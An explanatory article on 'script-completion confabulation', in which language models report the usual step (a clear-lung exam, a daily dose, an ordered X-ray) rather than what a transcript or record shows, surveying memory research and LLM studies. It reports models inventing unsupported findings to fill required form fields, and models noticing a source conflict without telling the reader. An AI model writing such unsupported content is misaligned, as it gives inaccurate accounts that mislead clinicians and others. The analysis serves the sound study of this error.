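# Script-completion confabulation: when language models report the usual next step instead of what happened

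## What script-completion confabulation is

Script-completion confabulation is a type of error in which a language model states a typical step or finding as fact when the source does not support it. The source is whatever the model is supposed to report on, such as a transcript, record, image, specification or log. A script is the expected sequence of steps in a familiar kind of event, such as a restaurant meal or a visit to the doctor. The error sometimes appears in notes of medical visits, summaries of court cases, accounts of changes to programs, and other documents that report what happened elsewhere.

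In an invented clinic visit, a patient says, "I've had a dry cough for three weeks, but no fever." The doctor asks whether she still takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. "Every other day," she answers. "Daily makes me dizzy." The doctor explains that lisinopril can cause a cough, stops it and prescribes losartan instead. He offers a chest X-ray, but she would rather wait. He agrees, and they say goodbye. A language model given a short transcript of this visit might write the following note.

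| Sentence in the note | What the transcript contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for three weeks, no fever. | The patient says both | Supported |
| Denies chest pain. | Nobody mentions chest pain | Merely typical |
| Takes lisinopril daily. | She takes it every other day | False |
| Lungs clear on examination. | No examination | Merely typical |
| Chest X-ray ordered. | The doctor offers one, the patient declines | False |
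| Lisinopril stopped, losartan started. | The doctor does both | Supported |
| Return in two weeks if the cough persists. | No follow-up plan | Merely typical |

Five of the note's seven sentences lack support in the source, but a colleague who had only the note would find nothing odd in it. These five sentences show the three forms of the error. A model can add a usual step where the source has nothing, as with the chest pain, the lungs and the return visit. It can replace an atypical detail with the usual one, as with the daily dose. Or it can record as done a step that somebody only planned, offered or withdrew, as with the X-ray.

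Replacement removes both the patient's dizziness and her real dose from the record. "Denies chest pain" is a boilerplate negative, a routine statement that something is absent, and it reports a question and an answer that never occurred.

Script-completion confabulation is not a standard term. Most studies, including audits of AI-written medical notes, use the terms hallucination or fabrication, which also cover many errors unrelated to scripts. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) uses a related term, pattern-completion bias, for models that see both the code and a screenshot of a web page and answer with the value that the rest of the code suggests, even though the screenshot shows something else. The two terms overlap only partly, because in pattern-completion bias the expectation can come from other elements in the same file rather than from knowledge of how an event usually goes.

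"Confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where it means producing a false memory without intending to deceive. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) prefer the word to "hallucination", partly because it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences. They understand it as an impulse to make a self-consistent story out of incomplete information. They used a classifier to score how story-like answers were in three collections of dialogue, and hallucinated answers scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three. The averages were 0.620 and 0.518 in one collection, but only 0.655 and 0.638 in another. This fits the idea that confabulation fills gaps in information, but a story-like answer is not necessarily a typical one, and people wrote the answers in the first of these collections.

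### Scripts, and what readers remember

Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced scripts to give a computer program the knowledge of everyday situations that people bring to a story. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, calls a script "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". A script has roles (customer, waitress, cashier) and slots, with requirements on what can fill each slot. His restaurant script runs through entering, ordering, eating and exiting, and each action creates the conditions for the next. Some parts allow alternatives, such as paying the waitress or going to the cashier, but eating and paying are essential to a restaurant visit.

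A program with such a script is designed to fill in the missing parts of a story. In Schank's example, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless. The program's representation of the story would contain the whole restaurant script, including the assumption that John sat down, which isn't in the story. This is a sensible way to understand stories, because people leave out what everyone knows, and a listener who couldn't fill it in would follow very little.

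The problem starts when assumptions are no longer labeled as assumptions. SAM, the program that Schank and Abelson described, labeled only some of its assumptions. Course slides from the University of Pittsburgh's *Understanding Connected Text* reproduce its answers about John, a customer who receives a burnt hamburger and leaves. When asked whether John sat down, SAM answered "Probably." When asked whether he paid, it answered no without qualification and gave his anger as the reason, although the story doesn't mention his anger or the bill. The invented clinic note also contains no "probably."

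People complete scripts too, and *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) measured how often. The researchers first checked that people share scripts by asking students to list about 20 usual actions for a familiar situation. Of the 730 actions that 33 students listed for a restaurant meal, only four were listed by just one student. For a visit to the doctor, at least a quarter of 24 students listed the doctor's examination and at least a quarter listed making another appointment, which are two of the steps that the clinic note adds.

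In the recall experiment, 18 students read 18 stories of about eight lines each. Every story included some actions from a script and left out others. One included John checking in with the doctor's receptionist but left out his entering the office. After 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down each story, word for word where they could. When they had read only one story based on a given script, they recalled on average 3.03 actions that the story contained and 0.80 script actions that it did not. The unstated actions made up 19% of everything they recalled. That share rose to 31% when they had also read a second story based on the same script, such as a visit to the dentist as well as a visit to the doctor. With three stories it was 28%, and Bower and colleagues could not explain why it levelled off.

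In free recall, the students may have been retelling the stories loosely rather than misremembering them. A recognition test with 45 other students is harder to explain that way. Half an hour after reading, they rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, unstated script actions 3.91, and plausible but false sentences 1.71. The rating for unstated actions is close to the middle of the scale, so after one story the readers were more unsure than deceived. After two and three related stories, it rose to 4.62 and 4.81 respectively, which means readers leaned towards thinking they had read those actions.

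Bower and colleagues explain the result with two kinds of memory. Reading leaves traces of the particular sentences, and it also activates the general script, including the steps that the text skipped. The sentence traces fade. A reader who finds no trace of a sentence then relies on how active the matching step in the script is, and cannot tell whether the text or the script activated it. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* cites experiments from other laboratories, published in 1979 and 1980, in which people also recalled or recognised typical actions that they had never read.

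People remembered some departures from the script better than its ordinary actions. In the last experiment, 24 students recalled 53% of the interruptions in a set of stories, against 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of irrelevant remarks. They recalled 60% of obstacles, such as a menu in French that the customer cannot read. They recalled 42% of simple errors, such as a waitress bringing a hot dog instead of a hamburger, which was not reliably better than for ordinary actions. The patient's "every other day" resembles the hot dog more than the menu, because it is an unexpected value in a standard slot and the visit continues as usual.

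### Script knowledge in language models

In an early attempt to get scripts from language models, Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, prompted GPT-2 for the steps of baking a cake. One of its lists put the cake on the table before baking it. BART and T5 produced no steps at all. Good lists required extra training on human examples and a filter for irrelevant, repeated and misplaced steps.

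Two years later, that extra training was no longer necessary. Gunjal and Durrett (2023), in *Drafting Event Schemas using Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 what happens before, during and after events such as kidnappings and disease outbreaks. With a single prompting strategy, each model covered about 39% of the events on human-written lists. Pooling several prompts raised GPT-3.5's coverage for kidnappings from 52% to 91% on one reference list, but it also raised the number of proposed events from 15 to 127.

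*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) queried GPT-4o-mini ten times about the daily routine of an average person and grouped the answers into a standard set of events in a standard order. Bower's students had done the same job for lectures and restaurants. The study shows how far researchers trusted the model as an authority on what is normal, but it doesn't test the model's script knowledge.

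Models, like people, have learned how a visit to the doctor usually goes, but they make their errors under different conditions. Bower's readers had put the stories away half an hour before the test, whereas a model writing a clinic note still has the transcript in its context. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model repeated strings of twenty digits without a mistake, while the people averaged 6.88 digits. Models can still fail to retrieve something from a very long record, but fading memory cannot explain why a model writes "daily" instead of "every other day" when the transcript is only a few lines long.

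Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models have false memories. In the standard test, people study a list of related words and later "recognise" a related word that was not on it. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) puts the rate of false recognition at about 0.55 for people and zero for language models, and points out that human memory has no external record to check. Cao (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that models falsely remember related words. Neither result shows much about clinic notes, where the task is to report what happened rather than to recognise words.

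An attention task may come closer. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) had six open models respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. The models were almost always right when the surrounding letters called for the same response, but only about 40% to 60% of the time when those letters called for the other one. The models had the information they needed, but often gave the competing response. De Langis and colleagues concede that the models may also have had trouble with the idea of a centre.

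*Pattern over Pixels* describes something similar in written explanations, where some models remark that an element on the page looks wider or narrower than the rest, then give the standard value anyway. A written explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside a model, but forgetting describes these cases poorly. A better candidate is the model's prior, which is the probability it gives to a piece of text before it uses the details of the source.

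### Typical, true and supported

A sentence in a note can be typical, true or supported, and none of these guarantees either of the others. It is typical if what it describes happens often in cases of that kind (a high base rate), true if it matches what happened, and supported if the source states it or it follows from what the source states.

If the doctor in the example silently listened to the patient's chest and heard nothing unusual, "lungs clear" is true but still unsupported, because the model had no way of knowing. "No fever" is supported, but it would be false if the patient had a slight fever and didn't notice. Her real dose, every other day, is supported but not at all typical.

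Unsupported sentences can be a problem even when they usually turn out to be true. Suppose that "lungs clear" is true for 90 of every 100 visits for a cough, and that a model writes it every time. The sentence is 90% accurate, but a reader learns nothing about any one patient from it, because the model would have written it whatever happened at the visit. It is also wrong for the ten visits where the lungs were not clear, which is when the reader most needs to know.

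Sui and colleagues point to earlier work in which some hallucinated content in summaries proved factual and potentially useful. That is a defence of adding background knowledge, such as a remark that lisinopril lowers blood pressure, but not of claiming that a particular doctor examined a particular chest.

When somebody will act on a document, only a strict reading of "follows from" is safe. On that reading, a statement lacks support if it could be false without any change to the source. In a short text that Bower and colleagues use, John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Nearly everyone will conclude that he ate, though he might have sent the plate back. That inference is harmless in an anecdote, but the same kind of inference from "the doctor prescribed antibiotics" to "the patient completed the course" could mislead the next doctor.

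### Telling a script from other causes

Other errors can put unsupported statements into a report. Mishearing happens before the report is written, so if speech recognition turns "fifty" into "fifteen", the report may accurately reflect a faulty transcript. Arbitrary invention, such as a made-up name or date, fills a gap that has no usual value, so a second run will probably produce a different name or date. An invented citation is a mixed case, because convention makes a reference likely at that point in a legal brief or a paper, but no script supplies the title and page number.

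A script is a reasonable explanation when the model both adds the same unsupported detail to its accounts of different sources of one kind and produces that detail when it has no source. For example, a researcher could collect twenty transcripts of visits for a cough, none with a follow-up plan, have a model write a note from each, and count how many notes contain "return in two weeks". The researcher could then ask the same model for a typical note of such a visit without giving it a transcript.

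The same sentence could recur across notes because an instruction demands a follow-up section or because all the transcripts share a fault. If the model also writes the sentence when it has no source, that shows only that it knows the script. Together, these findings show that the model tends to write the sentence in this kind of document, but they cannot prove where the sentence in a particular note came from.

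## Why the usual continuation can outweigh the source

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, it receives the beginning of a passage, mostly from the internet, and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. To write, the model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a model is asked to write a clinic note from a transcript, the transcript and the request are the earlier part of that text. Further training teaches models to follow instructions, but instructions also work by changing which token is likely to come next.

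In the invented clinic visit, the patient takes her lisinopril every other day. Once the model has written "Takes lisinopril", her words in the transcript make "every other day" more likely, while the medical texts in the training data make "daily" more likely. Both influences are combined in the same set of probabilities, and no later step checks which of them a word came from.

### Prior odds and the weight of the source

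Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with evidence, separates the two influences:

P(U | S) / P(A | S) = [P(U) / P(A)] × [P(S | U) / P(S | A)]

U is the usual text ("daily"), A is the atypical text ("every other day") and S is the source, in this case the transcript. The prior odds, P(U) / P(A), are how much more likely "daily" is than "every other day" before the model uses the transcript. The weight of the source, P(S | U) / P(S | A), is how well the transcript fits "daily" compared with "every other day".

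Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 for "daily", and the transcript favours "every other day" by 1,000 to 1. The odds of "daily" are then 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1 to 1, so "daily" has a probability of about 9% and "every other day" about 91%.

Now suppose the model uses only part of the evidence. We can express this by raising the weight of the source to a power w, where 1 means full use and 0 means that the transcript has no effect. With w at one half, the model uses the square root of the evidence, so 1,000 to 1 shrinks to about 32 to 1. The odds of "daily" become 99/32, or about 3.1 to 1, and its probability rises to about 76%. The model still uses the same transcript, but the usual text is now more likely.

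One half is an arbitrary choice, and nobody has measured w for a clinic note. With these numbers, the two wordings are equally likely when w is about 0.67. A model that always picks the most probable wording would write "every other day" above that point and "daily" below it, so a small drop in w can make its notes consistently wrong. The result also depends on the strength of the prior. If the prior odds were 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, "daily" would have a probability of only 22% with w still at one half.

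Even when the model makes full use of the source, the usual text keeps a 9% probability. That might be a reasonable amount of doubt about what the patient actually takes, but it doesn't belong in a record of what she said.

### When the transcript contains nothing on the point

The invented note also includes "lungs clear on examination", although the transcript contains no examination. No atypical detail in the transcript conflicts with this usual phrase, but the lack of any mention is evidence that no examination took place, so the base rate alone doesn't justify including the phrase.

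Suppose doctors examine the chest in 90% of visits for a cough, and mention it aloud in 80% of those. Out of 1,000 visits, 900 include an examination, and 180 of their transcripts don't mention it. The other 100 visits include no examination, so 280 transcripts have no mention in total. Doctors examined the chest in 180 of those 280 visits, or about 64%, which is well below the 90% base rate.

A model that adds an examination to 1,000 such transcripts will be wrong in about 357 of them, rather than the 100 expected from the base rate. The more consistently doctors mention their examinations aloud, the more often the insertion will be wrong. If they mentioned only half of them, an examination would still have taken place in 82% of the transcripts that don't mention one, but if they mentioned all of them, every insertion would be false. "Lungs clear" also reports a result, which may be wrong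 even if the examination took place.

The other 643 insertions are true but unsupported. A well-calibrated model would write that the transcript mentions no examination, but scoring rules that reward a lucky guess over a blank encourage models to guess.

### Probable answers to exact questions

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayes' rule to explain why a model might use only part of the evidence. When a task has exactly one correct output, the input should determine it, and the output's prior probability should make no difference. But a trained model estimates the relationship between inputs and outputs imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible and the prior helps determine which one it produces. The paper adds that a model can behave this way without calculating a prior and a weight separately.

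"Embers of Autoregression" tested the prediction that models are more accurate when the correct output is probable text, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with only one correct answer. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable outputs and 53% for improbable ones. Some of the mistakes looked plausible. In one cipher message, GPT-4 decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth" and "Copyright" as "Prophetic". In a counting task, it gave the rounder number 30 for a string of 29 letters.

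Reasoning before answering reduced these errors but did not remove the pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens on improbable answers. But it had almost no trouble with some unusual tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words. These models are old, and current ones may well solve all of these puzzles. The results are useful mainly because they isolate the effect. A cipher has only one correct answer, so how probable that answer is should not affect whether the model gets it right.

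In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model, which neither earlier experiment did. They gave Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, three tasks: counting identical letters, decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and joining the first letters of several words into a new word. In each task, the model did better when the answer was common. When counting, it did well on lengths that were multiples of ten but got most other lengths wrong every time.

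One of their examples shows the conflict. The model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving every letter back one place. It worked through the letters and got all seven right: i, n, f, i, d, e, l. On the last line it wrote "infield". The correct word, "infidel", begins with the token "inf", but the model produced the more likely token "in" and continued with "field". The correct letters were already in its context, a few lines up in its own answer.

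To locate the prior, the researchers first had the model guess an answer before it received any coded text, and recorded how strongly it favoured each of thousands of words. Then they supplied the coded text and used the logit lens, which translates the state of each of the network's 32 layers into scores for possible next tokens. In most layers, these scores correlated with the earlier guesses either on all questions or on none, so the prior appears in particular layers rather than evenly throughout the network. The correlation doesn't show that those layers cause the error, but it suggests that the model might contain the right answer in a form the prior hasn't yet affected.

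Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the model to give that answer. They added the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a small set of examples. None of the test answers appeared in those examples, so the model could not simply memorize them.

| Llama 3, share of correct answers | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
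|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction is the cleaner evidence because it contains no information about how to count or form acronyms. The gains therefore suggest that the model could already do more than its answers showed. But on the cipher task, which produced "infield", the gain is small enough to be due to chance, so asking the model to ignore the prior is evidently not a dependable remedy.

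The effect of fine-tuning is much larger but harder to interpret, because training on 2,000 to 8,000 examples, repeated 50 times, may teach the model a new skill as well as help it use one it already had. The researchers checked this by having the model multiply three-digit numbers and write out a given number of letters, two tasks where no answer is common enough to have a strong prior. Fine-tuning helped there too, but less. After fine-tuning, counting errors also varied with the length of the string, and the model no longer did better on multiples of ten. Both findings fit the view that fine-tuning weakened the prior, though it probably taught the model something as well.

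Direct attempts to reduce the prior's influence mostly failed. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's internal state that seemed to control whether the model followed its context or its prior. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted Llama 3 along that direction, accuracy fell to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when two facts share most of their wording and one is much more frequent in the training data. The paper defines overshadowing as a model responding to a prompt that combines shared words with a distinctive detail by giving the answer that belongs to a more common detail. In its opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un" because the country outweighs the word "singer". In the clinic note, "lisinopril"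 would be the shared wording and "every other day" the distinctive detail.

The effect is measured by dividing how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong, by how often it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is right. A ratio near 1 means the distinctive detail makes almost no difference.

To control what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues trained them from scratch on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. The common pattern outnumbered the rare one by 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 to 1. The error ratio R rose with the logarithm of this imbalance P:

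R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount of error, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The researchers found curves of the same shape for model size and for the length of the shared wording relative to the distinctive detail. They then used the curves to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and their predictions were off by 8% on average.

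One of those fine-tuning tasks resembles script completion. The model learned five statements that placed events in Dubai and one that placed an event in Istanbul. It then tended to answer "Dubai" whichever event the question described.

Length may matter more than frequency for clinical notes, because an atypical detail is often a word or two in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation. In an informal test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of survival, but specified that the cat was already dead when it went in. When the question was brief, GPT-4o put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When the question described the rest of the apparatus at length, GPT-4o answered 50%. This is a single example, but it illustrates the error well because the model handled the unusual detail correctly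 until the question included more of the usual story.

The claim that larger models do worse has weaker support. The models in the size experiment ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and came from several families, so design varied along with size. The paper gives the number of training tokens as 19.6 million in the text but 1.96 million in a table. Even at the higher figure, the largest model had more than 600 parameters per training token. In ordinary training, tokens far outnumber parameters. OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters that the paper also examines, has a training corpus of about three trillion tokens, or more than 400 per parameter.

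Random tokens also have no meaning. A larger model might distinguish "daily" from "every other day" better because it has learned what the words imply, and an experiment with meaningless sequences can't show that advantage. A straight line on a logarithmic scale can't continue forever either, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. In the cipher experiments, o1 outscored GPT-4 but showed the same preference for probable answers, which seems a better guide to how newer models behave. The frequency effect is more believable because it also appeared when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary sentences, and they found examples of it in OLMo, where they could count mentions in the training corpus.

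### A document against the prior

In all these experiments the model has to work out the answer, whereas someone writing a report usually has a document that states it. Researchers have tested this situation by giving models documents that contradict what they would otherwise answer. The purpose of the test affects what counts as an error, because a model should follow the document, however odd it looks, when the user wants a report of it, but resist a false document when the user wants the truth.

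*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one, which in some cases had been altered. On the whole, the models favored the document over their own first answer. When the document was right and the model's first answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer in only about 4% to 7% of cases. When the document was wrong and the model's first answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time.

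The exceptions fit the odds formula. Models used the document less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability. For each ten-point rise in that probability, use of the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also followed a document less often when its value was further from the expected one. Drug doses were particularly difficult. Given the correct document, GPT-4o answered 99% of questions about names correctly, but only 86% of questions about doses.

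In one case, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference value was 30 mg, but without a document GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It repeated the document's figure when that was 30 mg or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the figure was 3 mg, 12 mg or 300 mg. Wu and colleagues count it as a success when a model ignores an absurd figure in favour of a correct one, which is reasonable for a reference question. But if a patient's record gave the dose as 12 mg, a note that gave 20 mg would contain the same kind of replacement that turned "every other day" into "daily".

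More recent models almost always follow short documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. He placed one sentence with a wrong answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When he told the models to use only the document, which he tried on 100 of the questions, all five gave the document's answer essentially every time.

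The models followed the new sentence less often when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. GPT-5.5 did so 94.6% of the time for obscure subjects but only 71.0% for well-known ones, so the prior had more influence where training had made it stronger. A model that drafts a note and then checks it against the transcript may be in a similar position, because the "daily" it wrote is already part of the text. This is an inference from trivia questions, and the experiment didn't include drafting.

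In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that models don't always follow a document when told to, which makes script-completion confabulation harder to prevent. They first established what each of six models, including GPT-5.2, would normally answer. Then they wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the absurd passage attributed them to a dance party.

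When the instructions were to answer only from the passage, every model did worse on passages that contradicted its prior knowledge than on passages that agreed with it. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd contradictions. This gives some support to the idea that more capable models can rely more on prior knowledge when a passage contradicts it, though one proprietary model among five small ones is weak evidence of a trend. Conflict made little difference when the task was to copy out the sentence containing the answer, but it hurt performance when the model had to paraphrase the passage or draw a conclusion from it, as most notes and summaries require.

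Several differences could explain why these results are less reassuring than Jeripity Venkata's. His documents were single sentences, and a wrong film director is believable. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and asked the model to explain itself before choosing among four answers, which gives the prior more chances to affect the result. Atypical details in real records fall somewhere between the two. "Every other day" is as believable as a wrong director, but it sits in a longer text, and the model has to preserve it when paraphrasing. I expect a result between near-perfect adherence to the source and a 31-point loss, but these experiments don't allow a more precise estimate.

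The same bias can affect a model that checks another model's work. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and an answer repeated the advice. GPT-4o's instructions were to judge whether the answer matched the reference answer, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

### Missed or overridden

A model might write "daily" because the patient's words had no effect on its choice, or because they had an effect but the prior was stronger. The note looks the same in both cases, but the first calls for making the detail more prominent, and the second for changing how the model weighs the source.

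*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* describes something closer to missing the distinctive detail than overriding it. In its formal description, the model gives the answer that the shared words alone would produce, as if the detail weren't there. But this is an interpretation of the outputs, and the researchers leave the study of the models' internal states to future work. "Infield" is a clear case of overriding, since the model had written down all the right letters. Some answers in the screenshot-to-code tests are also clear cases, because the models remark on an unusual width and then give the standard one.

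Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, looked for both failures in five current models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose advanced questions in health, psychology and economics that all five could answer reliably, supplied documents that argued for a wrong answer, and examined the models' reasoning and answers. Most often, a model followed the document without mentioning the contradiction, which appeared in only about a third of the answers. But Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

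These documents were false, so the error was following them, whereas in the clinic note the error was departing from the source. The experiment therefore can't show how often models override a correct source. It does show that a model can register a conflict without telling the reader. In realistic writing tasks, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all with the least plausible documents to roughly a quarter with the most plausible, so a model is unlikely to remark on a mildly unusual dose.

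The same study also suggests that noticing a discrepancy may not solve the problem. In every model, answers that flagged the contradiction were much more likely to keep the model's original view. That was the right outcome in this study, but in a clinic note, the same habit could make a model more likely to wrongly correct a dose it flags as odd than one it doesn't flag. Nobody seems to have tested this with a source that the model was supposed to report.

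Claude, by contrast, flagged the conflict far more often in its answers than in its reasoning, so a conflict can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning first. Luo and colleagues can establish that a model registered a conflict when it mentions one, but they can't conclude that it missed a conflict just because it didn't mention it.

Experiments that change the source offer another way to tell whether a model missed a detail or gave it too little weight. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradictory passage improved answers that had to come from the passage, about as much as adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's view. That result would fit either a missed detail or too little weight. For the clinic note, a researcher could ask the model that wrote "daily" how often the patient takes her tablets according to the transcript. If it answers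 "daily" again, it may have missed the detail. If it answers "every other day", it could retrieve the dose all along and made the error when writing the note.

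## Missing information, required fields and templates

Nobody examines the patient's chest in the invented clinic visit, and a model writing a free-form note could leave out any mention of an examination. But many clinics want notes in a fixed layout, which may include the heading "Examination". In notes that people write from scratch, findings usually follow that heading, because a doctor who did no examination has little reason to type it. A model trained on such notes can therefore treat the heading as evidence that an examination took place, even in a template, where it isn't evidence because the software prints it for every visit.

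A data form can be stricter. Suppose the clinic's form has a required field called "lungs" that accepts only "clear", "crackles" or "wheeze". Many systems enforce such a form with constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that the form doesn't allow. Without this constraint, the model might give "not examined" a probability of 90%, "clear" 8% and the other two 1% each. The software blocks "not examined" and rescales the remaining 10% to add up to 100%, so "clear" rises to 80%. If "clear" is chosen, the finished form doesn't show that the model had given "not examined" a probability of 90%.

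Sometimes the instructions require the model to invent an answer. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes rules for filling required fields that have no data. A text field gets hash signs, which a reader can spot, but a field with a fixed list of values gets the form's default or, if there is none, the first value on the list. If a form had no default for lungs and listed "clear" first, a model that followed these rules would report clear lungs for every patient whom nobody examined. Models can also fill in blanks in the source, as GPT-4 did with 15 redacted passages in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*.

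### The same question in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how much the answer format matters when the input doesn't contain the answer. His main material was 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. One post, for example, had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the counts.

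Each model answered the same question about the same post in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The other two were forms in JSON, a common text format for data. One form accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, while the other required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

Any specific answer had to be invented, so a simple program could score the forms. A language model scored the prose, and a second model from another family agreed with it 93% of the time. The table gives the share of answers that contained an invented reaction.

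| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in required fields, where it reported mixed opinions and listed three themes from replies it had never received. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0–13% and 91–100%.

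Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. His figures support this for GPT-5.5 and the smaller Gemma model, but less so for most of the others. Eight of the nine open models already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the rate had little room to rise when fields were required. Sonnet invented them about as often in all three formats.

Haiku and Opus have low rates in the last column because they mostly refused to fill in the form. Haiku wrote a prose explanation in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. Since Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models and Sonnet rarely refused, Usman attributes the refusals to training rather than size. Three models are enough to rule out a simple size trend within the family, but not to show what in the training made the difference.

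Instructions did not reliably prevent invention. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, the same instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three of the open models. Phi-4, another open model, went from 100% to 0% by returning empty fields, and Opus did well with or without the instruction. He ran ten trials per model, and ten inventions out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, but even that rate would show that the instruction can fail.

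A second set of inputs was 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it wrote prose or had an "insufficient evidence" option, but it invented something in every form with required fields. It made up the customer's mood in all 20 forms, complaints in three and a quotation in none. The mood field accepted only values from a list, while the quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write "no quote available".

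In one case, GPT-5.5 described a customer as "frustrated" based on a high priority and three earlier contacts. This is close to script-completion confabulation, because one would expect such a customer to be frustrated. Usman counted all inventions, typical or not, so his percentages are not rates of script-completion confabulation.

None of the Claude models, including Sonnet, invented anything about the tickets. Usman suggests that asking for a customer's exact words makes the invention more obvious than asking for the themes of a discussion. When the transcripts were included, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so their refusals did not come from general caution.

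Usman worked alone and used two kinds of artificial document, with 20 to 53 trials for each combination of model and format. He generated the documents from templates, so 40 similar posts may provide less evidence than 40 independent tests. He expects the same result with medical records but has not tested them.

### When a guess scores better than a blank

Usman thinks this happens because developers train models to follow a form as a strict rule and to abstain only as a mild preference, but he did not test that explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why the preference for abstaining might be weak. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero,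 so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t, so a model should answer only in that case. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9. At 0.75 the formula gives three, although the paper prints two.

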